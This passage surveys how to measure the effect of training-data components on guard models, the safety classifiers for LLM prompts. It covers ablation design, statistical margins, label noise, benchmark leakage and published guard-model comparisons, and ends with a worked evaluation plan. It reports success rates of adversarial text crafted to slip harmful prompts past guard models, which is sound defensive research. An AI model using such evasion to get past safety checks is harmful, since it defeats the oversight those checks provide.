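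Few published experiments vary the share of each class in a guard model's training data while keeping its total size fixed. Zheng and colleagues come closest. After fine-tuning, their model wrongly blocked many safe actions, so they tried several ways of giving safe examples more influence during reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the mean of the other two columns.

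| Training | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Plus ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.3 | 88.3 | 81.8 |
| With 70% safe examples | 84.5 | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| With three times the weight on safe examples | 85.4 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| With adaptive weights | 78.4 | 86.4 | 82.4 |

Across the settings, accuracy on each type of action varies by about 15 points, but the mean varies by only about 2. Changing the class share or the weights therefore mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other, much as changing the threshold would. The adaptive method compares accuracy on safe and unsafe actions during training and gives more weight to whichever is lower. The gap between its two accuracies is 8.0 points, about the same as for the two simpler methods (8.3 and 7.9), but in the opposite direction, towards blocking. A milder adjustment,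 such as 60% safe examples, might have matched the adaptive method.

In a separate test, the team compared 25% with 75% safe examples in reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 79.6% with 25% safe examples and 84.0% with 75%, while F1 was 81.2% and 83.2%, respectively. The starting model blocked too much, so 75% may not be a good share in general. Weighting the examples to cancel the difference in class size reduced the F1 gap from 1.9 points to 0.7. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, given the half-point variation that Sreedhar and colleagues found between random training samples.

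Research on chat models suggests that a component's best share can be small. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixed safety examples into the data for fine-tuning chat models on mathematics and other tasks, and a 10% share preserved safety best. As the share approached 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. The paper attributes this to noise in the added data, so cleaner examples might have a different best share.

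Ming and colleagues had the current guard model judge each example in a batch of 4,000 eight times. They called an example hard if the model was ever wrong or its average confidence was 80% or lower. They kept all the hard examples and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows recall and false positive rate (FPR) in per cent for two threats.

| Easy examples kept | Gambling: recall | Gambling: FPR | Gambling: examples | Role-play: recall | Role-play: FPR | Role-play: examples |
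|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.9 | 2.0 | 4,000 | 97.6 | 1.4 | 4,000 |
| None | 89.9 | 8.8 | 2,080 | 89.4 | 3.1 | 1,674 |
| More from the class the model handled worse | 96.6 | 8.0 | 2,980 | 95.3 | 1.4 | 2,368 |
| More from the class it handled better | 98.9 | 1.5 | 2,740 | 97.7 | 1.7 | 2,235 |

The current model missed most gambling requests, so the hard examples for that threat were mainly harmful. It wrongly flagged two-thirds of the harmless role-play requests, so the hard examples for role-play were mainly harmless. Training on hard examples alone shifted the mixture towards the class the model misjudged more often and removed the clear cases from both classes. Missed harmful requests and false flags both increased.

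Keeping more easy examples from the stronger side worked better than the reverse, even with fewer examples in total. For gambling, this mix cut the false positive rate from 8.0% to 1.5%, and for role-play it raised recall from 95.3% to 97.7%. It also performed about as well as the full batch, with between just over half and two-thirds of the examples. Developers who collect a guard model's mistakes for retraining therefore also need to keep examples it already gets right.

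## How can the effect of one component be measured?

Developers can design an ablation in several ways. Suppose a mixture has 100,000 examples, and 20,000 of them are hard negatives.

| Design | Mixtures compared | What the difference measures | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | all 100,000; the 80,000 others | how much the finished mixture depends on the hard negatives | amount of data, class share |
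| Add to a baseline | 30,000 from one public dataset; the same plus the hard negatives | how much they help a simple mixture | amount of data, class share |
| Replace | all 100,000; the 80,000 others plus 20,000 ordinary harmless examples | whether hard negatives are worth more than ordinary text | the substitute text has its own effect |
| Vary the share | 100,000 examples with 0, 5,000, 20,000 or 40,000 hard negatives | which share works best | the amount of the other data |

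Most of the developers discussed so far measured a component's effect by removing it. Choi and colleagues left out each of ExpGuard's three sources in turn, and Nandwana and colleagues retrained Roblox Guard 1.0 with identical settings but 45% less data. Liu and colleagues instead started with WildGuard's data and added to it, and *SingGuard-NSFA* compares each of two data sources alone with the two merged.

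The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple way to test new data sources for a general language model. Each trial run takes half of its data from the mixture of the previous large run and half from the new source. Every trial uses the same recipe, with a small model and a short run to save computation. This makes new sources easy to compare with each other, but a source that helps at 50% of the data may have no effect at 2%, so guard model developers would still need to test the share they plan to use.

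### How two useful components can both look useless

Suppose a mixture contains role-play attacks written by a red team and role-play attacks written by a language model. These invented F1 scores come from a test of role-play attacks:

| Mixture | F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither component | 70 |
| Red-team attacks only | 84 |
| Synthetic attacks only | 84 |
| Both | 85 |

Removing either component from the full mixture costs 1 point, so a developer who tests them one at a time might drop both and lose 15 points. The interaction measures the overlap:

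interaction = both − first only − second only + neither = 85 − 84 − 84 + 70 = −13

A negative interaction means that the components' benefits largely overlap. The interaction can also be positive. Adding only harmful encoded requests might lower F1 from 70 to 66, because the model starts flagging all encoded text, and adding only harmless ones might lower it to 69. If adding both raises F1 from 70 to 82, the interaction is +17, even though adding either one alone would have looked like a mistake.

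Testing every combination of seven components takes 128 training runs. Training once on the full mixture, once without each component, and once without each pair takes 29 runs and reveals most overlaps. Developers can save more runs by leaving out only the pairs they expect to overlap, such as two sources of attacks.

### What a sound comparison keeps equal

A comparison needs five controls:

- Both mixtures have the same number of examples and the same share of harmful ones.
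- Both models train for the same number of steps, from the same base model.
- The developers train each version several times with different random seeds.
- They report a confidence interval for the difference.
- They set each model's threshold by the same rule, on data that is in neither the training set nor the test set.

Training for the same number of steps does not make up for having less data. With 100 examples per step, three passes through 100,000 examples take 3,000 steps. If the developers remove 40,000 examples, three passes take only 1,800. Five passes would restore the 3,000 steps, but the model would see each remaining example five times instead of three and might memorise more of them. Replacing the removed examples with others keeps both the number of steps and the number of passes the same.

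*Baszta* shows why the threshold rule matters. It compares a Polish classifier with Sójka, a Polish guard model of similar size. When the developers tuned both models' thresholds on the same data, Sójka had a macro F1 (the average over categories) of 78.2% and their classifier 71.2%. In an earlier comparison, they had tuned only their own model's thresholds, and it had scored 69.9% against Sójka's 61.9%.

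The data used for tuning also has to contain harmless text. *Baszta* first tuned its thresholds on a set of 520 prompts, 505 of which are about crime, and the resulting thresholds flagged crime in every harmless message. *Baszta* also credits 340 synthetic crime prompts with raising F1 for crime on this set from 67.5% to 98.5%. But a program that flags all 520 prompts would also score 98.5%, and an earlier version of the classifier reached the same score without the synthetic prompts. The gain may mean only that the later model flags nearly everything in this test.

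### Which differences are too small to interpret?

Recall measured on n harmful items has a standard error of

√(r(1 − r) / n)

where r is the recall. If a guard model catches 90 of 100 harmful items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points, so the model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The margin on the difference between two models is larger, because both scores are uncertain.

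| Harmful test items | Margin on a recall of 90% | Margin on the difference between two such models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±8.3 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points | ±2.1 points |

The last column assumes that each model is tested on different items. Testing both on the same items usually narrows the margin, because only the items on which the models disagree affect the comparison. Suppose recall rises from 90% to 93% on the same 100 items because the new model catches five that the old one missed and misses two that the old one caught. If the models were equally good, seven disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time, so this 3-point gain is weak evidence of improvement.

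F1 has no simple formula for its error, so developers can estimate it with a bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. *Baszta* does this for the comparison with Sójka. The 7-point difference in macro F1 has a 95% interval from 26 points in Sójka's favour to 5 points in Baszta's. The interval is wide partly because vulgar language counts for a fifth of the average, but only four of the 520 prompts contain any.

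These margins don't include the variation between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and developers train each version three times, the margin on the difference is about ±2.3 points, however large the test is. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because changing the data also changes which examples the model sees at each training step.

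Making more comparisons also produces more chance findings. A developer who checks 20 categories at the usual 5% level should expect about one to show a "significant" change even if the component does nothing. *Baszta* reports a 1.1% probability that its small lead over Sójka in micro F1 (which pools all the categories) is due to chance, but notes that correcting for its five comparisons with Sójka would leave that lead at the edge of significance.

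### How a test can reward the wrong thing

A confidence interval covers only random error, but a test can also favour a component systematically, most obviously when the same people or the same generator produced both the component and the test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with 105,000 texts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, using small classifiers trained on the internal representations of four language models. AUROC was at least 0.996 when training and test items came from the same datasets, but fell to between 0.83 and 0.92 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn.

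Another classifier could identify the dataset a text came from with up to 97% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless texts, so recognising the source is often enough to get the label right. A gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both classes, so this is only part of the explanation. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets, changed the results by less than 2 points. Fomin held out datasets only for these small classifiers, and fine-tuned guard models may depend on the source to a different degree.

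An effect measured on data from the training sources can even reverse on data from other sources. In *Baszta*, giving more weight to rare categories raised macro F1 on validation data from the training sources but lowered it on outside prompts.

Leaked test items cause a more extreme version of the problem. Baszta's developers found 899 of the 900 items from a public Polish benchmark in their training data. Their model had an F1 of 99.7% on the benchmark, and altering the text didn't lower its scores, because most of the altered items were in the training data too. They excluded the benchmark. Their check found only exact copies, ignoring capitals and spacing, so it would miss paraphrases and translations, many of which an embedding search can find.

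A sudden drop on new data can have causes other than leakage. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps public data and an F1 of zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 unseen items, and attributes the difference to memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors consists of plainly worded requests, and the detector is designed to find prompt injections. Fomin found that it caught 74% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests, so the zero may reflect a different definition of an attack.

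### What wrong labels do to an ablation

If a share e of the items labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the model flags a share f of those, then

measured recall = (1 − e) · true recall + e · f

Noisy test labels can make a useful component appear to reduce performance. Suppose 10% of the test items labelled harmful are actually benign, and adding hard negatives cuts the share of these mislabelled items that the model flags from 60% to 20%. Measured recall falls by 4 points, although the model misses no more harm than before.

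*HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that such errors are common. Its developers reviewed 1,420 of the models' apparent mistakes and judged the benchmark wrong in 731 cases. By their count, 77% of the apparent misses were harmless, such as a request for a joke about men, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms were harmful. After correction, the smaller model's F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3%. However, they judged their own models by their own policy and reviewed only the apparent mistakes, so they couldn't find cases where a model and the benchmark were both wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) also finds many doubtful labels among its model's errors on five benchmarks, including short remarks such as "Like a gun?" that nobody could judge without context.

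Checking a small random sample of labels gives only limited evidence that the rest are correct. Two annotators reviewed 128 of the 200,314 examples in GuardSet, the training data in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. One agreed with every label and the other with all but one. Even if both had agreed with every label, the error rate in the full dataset could still be as high as about 2.3%, or roughly 4,600 wrong labels.

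### What counts as harmless?

Labels can also be correct by one definition and wrong by another. With thresholds unchanged, Baszta's model wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe text from its validation data and 11% of the harmless posts in a cyberbullying test. In a third test, it flagged 86% of the "harmless" items, which were posts that a Polish social network had left online, many of them full of profanity. Sójka flagged only 23% of these and also had a higher F1, so the test is usable, but it measures whether a moderator would remove a post rather than whether the post contains harmful language.

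Reducing several labels to one creates similar conflicts. WildGuard's test has separate labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful response and a refusal. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that some responses refuse and then help anyway, so a single verdict can't match all three labels. *PolyGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model for 17 languages, handles differing definitions more openly. Two test sets lacked suitable labels, so its developers had GPT-4o label every item in them twice, once under Llama Guard 3's policy and once under the policy of Aegis, an NVIDIA dataset.

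### What an average can hide

A single category can also dominate an average or be hidden by it. Two resource-abuse examples dominated the average in SingGuard-NSFA's cross-source test. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged an average of 23.9% of harmless prompts across the 17 languages in PolyGuard's multilingual test set, but 68.5% in Hindi and 62.7% in Thai.

*HaloGuard 1.0* compares the rates at which its model wrongly flagged prompts in a multilingual test with 4.3%, the model's rate on other, English-only tests. In the multilingual test, the model wrongly flagged 22.1% of the English prompts, almost the same as for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (22.5%). For those languages, the difference from 4.3% comes from the test, not the language. More Chinese training data would probably not have closed the gap, although the comparison with 4.3% suggests that it would.

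### Why fix the false positive rate?

Recall alone can overstate the effect of a new component, because a component can raise recall simply by making a model flag more. Fomin compared four versions of the instructions for the same language model, used as a judge, without retraining it. The version with the lowest recall caught 11% of injections hidden in outside content and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless text, while the version with the highest recall caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

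To prevent this, developers can choose an acceptable false positive rate on ordinary traffic, set each model's threshold to match it, and compare recall. Measuring that rate precisely takes a lot of harmless text. With 500 messages, a 1% rate means five false positives, and the margin of error is almost as large as the rate. With 10,000 messages, the margin is ±0.2 percentage points. Developers then keep the same thresholds for every other test, because an operator can't choose a new one for each kind of message.

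Four kinds of text need separate results:

- Hard negatives are all harmless, so the relevant number is the false positive rate. It reveals whether the model still relies on topic words.
- Obfuscated text needs both recall and a false positive rate, since Akhi's classifier learned to catch encoded attacks by flagging encoded text in general.
- Rare harms need their own recall, because they barely affect an average.
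- Unseen policies reveal whether a component has weakened the model's ability to follow rules it wasn't trained on.

Breaking results down by type of post helps explain them. On a Polish version of HateCheck, a test suite that groups posts by type, Baszta's hate detector correctly classified about 93% of posts that contain profanity but no hate, but only 48% to 61% of posts that quote or refer to hate speech in order to oppose it. These results suggest that the training data is missing hard negatives of the second type, which the overall F1 of 64% would not show.

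### PolyGuard: 19 guard models in eight domains

*PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the policy-based benchmark discussed earlier as *Poly-Guard*, and is unrelated to the multilingual guard model. Kang, Chen and colleagues tested 19 guard models in eight domains, including finance, law, social media and code generation. The full paper, *Poly-Guard*, reports large differences between domains and categories. IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had an F1 of 90% in finance and 64% in code generation. On Instagram's rules, the 19 models averaged 72% for hate speech but 27% for identity misrepresentation.

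Newer models didn't improve in every category. From the first Llama Guard to the fourth, average F1 rose from 29% to 61% on Instagram's rules and from 5% to 69% on misinformation. But F1 on hate speech fell from 78% to 73% between the third version and the fourth. In social media, the 19 models averaged 70% precision and 48% recall, so they missed about half of the violations.

The benchmark pairs each unsafe example with a safe one on the same topic, so two baselines are easy to calculate. Flagging everything gives an F1 of about 67%, higher than any of the 19 models scored in code generation. Flagging a random share q of the items gives a recall of q, a precision of 50% and an F1 of q / (q + 0.5). The F1 of the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 is within about a point of that formula's result in every domain. In finance, for example, its recall is 44.6%, so the formula gives an F1 of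 47.1%, and its published F1 is 46.9%.

Kang and colleagues cite the smaller model's higher average F1 (48.5%, compared with 42.3% for the eight-billion-parameter version) as evidence that smaller guard models can do better. The small model more likely scored higher because it was close to guessing in this test, while the large one flagged too little.

### Artificial Analysis: a comparison made with NVIDIA

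In 2026, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis published a smaller comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. It partnered with NVIDIA, which had several models in the comparison, but says it did the analysis independently. The test used 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuard's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. It didn't cover responses, conversations or agents.

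Artificial Analysis concluded that no guard model is best for every use, because some caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more safe ones, while others did the reverse. It therefore reports recall and specificity (the share of safe prompts let through) as well as F1. It recommends favouring recall where a miss could be very harmful, and specificity where blocking honest users is worse.

The headline score averages F1 over the three test sets with equal weight, which stops ToxicChat from dominating. But F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. A guard model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both sets would have an F1 of 70% on ToxicChat and 92% on XSTest.

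The models also received different instructions. Some used their built-in policy, some used their developer's published template, and others, including gpt-oss-safeguard, used a policy written by Artificial Analysis. This is a reasonable way to test products as people would use them, but Fomin's results with four sets of instructions suggest that a different policy could have changed some scores considerably.

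### Why a ranking can't isolate the effect of data

Comparing the scores of finished guard models doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the models also differ in base model, training method, policy and threshold. Even two NVIDIA models in the comparison differ in several ways. *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3* builds on a Meta model and uses a synthetic multilingual dataset, while *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) builds on a Google model and also accepts images.

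Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five leading guard models all caught, then added text designed to get the examples past a guard model. These attacks succeeded 20% of the time against WildGuard and 93% of the time against the five-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. WildGuard's training data includes tens of thousands of adversarial prompts, but its developers found in an ablation that those prompts explain only part of its lead on adversarial text. Measuring how large that part is requires retraining the same base model on different mixtures.

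### A worked plan for one new component

Suppose a company runs a guard model for a programming assistant, trained on 200,000 examples, and wants to add 8,000 encoded requests. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, the team write down what would count as success. Recall on obfuscated harm has to rise by at least 5 points, and no other result may worsen by more than a set limit. Each rule applies to the less favourable end of the 95% margin.
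2. They build three mixtures of 200,000 examples. One is the current mixture. In the second, 8,000 encoded attacks replace 8,000 other harmful examples. In the third, 4,000 encoded attacks and 4,000 harmless encoded requests replace other examples of the same class. The size and the harmful share therefore stay the same.
3. They train each mixture five times, with the same base model and number of steps.
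4. They collect test items from people and tools that had no part in the training data, use some encodings that appear only in the test, and search for near-duplicates. Two people label each item under the company's own policy without seeing any model's verdict.
5. They set every model's threshold to a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 ordinary harmless messages that are in neither the training data nor the tests.
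6. They run all the tests once, at those thresholds.

The invented results below are averages over the five runs, in per cent.

| Test | Items | Current | Attacks only | Attacks and harmless | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated harm, recall | 1,000 | 62 | 79 | 72 | gain of at least 5 |
| Harmless obfuscated text, false positives | 3,000 | 8 | 27 | 9 | rise of at most 3 |
| Hard negatives, false positives | 3,000 | 6 | 7 | 6 | rise of at most 3 |
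| Plain harm, recall | 2,000 | 90 | 90 | 89.5 | loss of at most 3 |
| Rare harms, recall | 400 | 75 | 74 | 74 | loss of at most 8 |
| Unseen policies, recall | 1,000 | 80 | 79.5 | 80 | loss of at most 4 |

The attacks-only mixture has the highest recall on obfuscated harm, but it fails because it flags more than a quarter of harmless encoded text, which programmers send every day. The mixture with both attacks and harmless encoded text raises recall by 10 points, with a margin of about ±4, so the gain is probably at least 6. Its false positives on harmless encoded text rise by 1 point, with a margin of ±1.4, which stays within the limit.

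The result for rare harms is the least certain. With 400 test items, the margin of error is ±6 points, so the test can't rule out a loss of 7 points. If the company considers such a loss too large for a category such as self-harm, it needs more test items before it decides.

If the gain appears in all five runs, the team can adopt the third mixture. They might also retrain the model without the existing misspelled examples to see whether the new component makes them redundant. Before the new model replaces the old one, both can run on the same live traffic, with only the old one blocking messages. People then label a random sample of the messages on which the two models disagree, which tests the change on real traffic rather than on generated or benchmark text.
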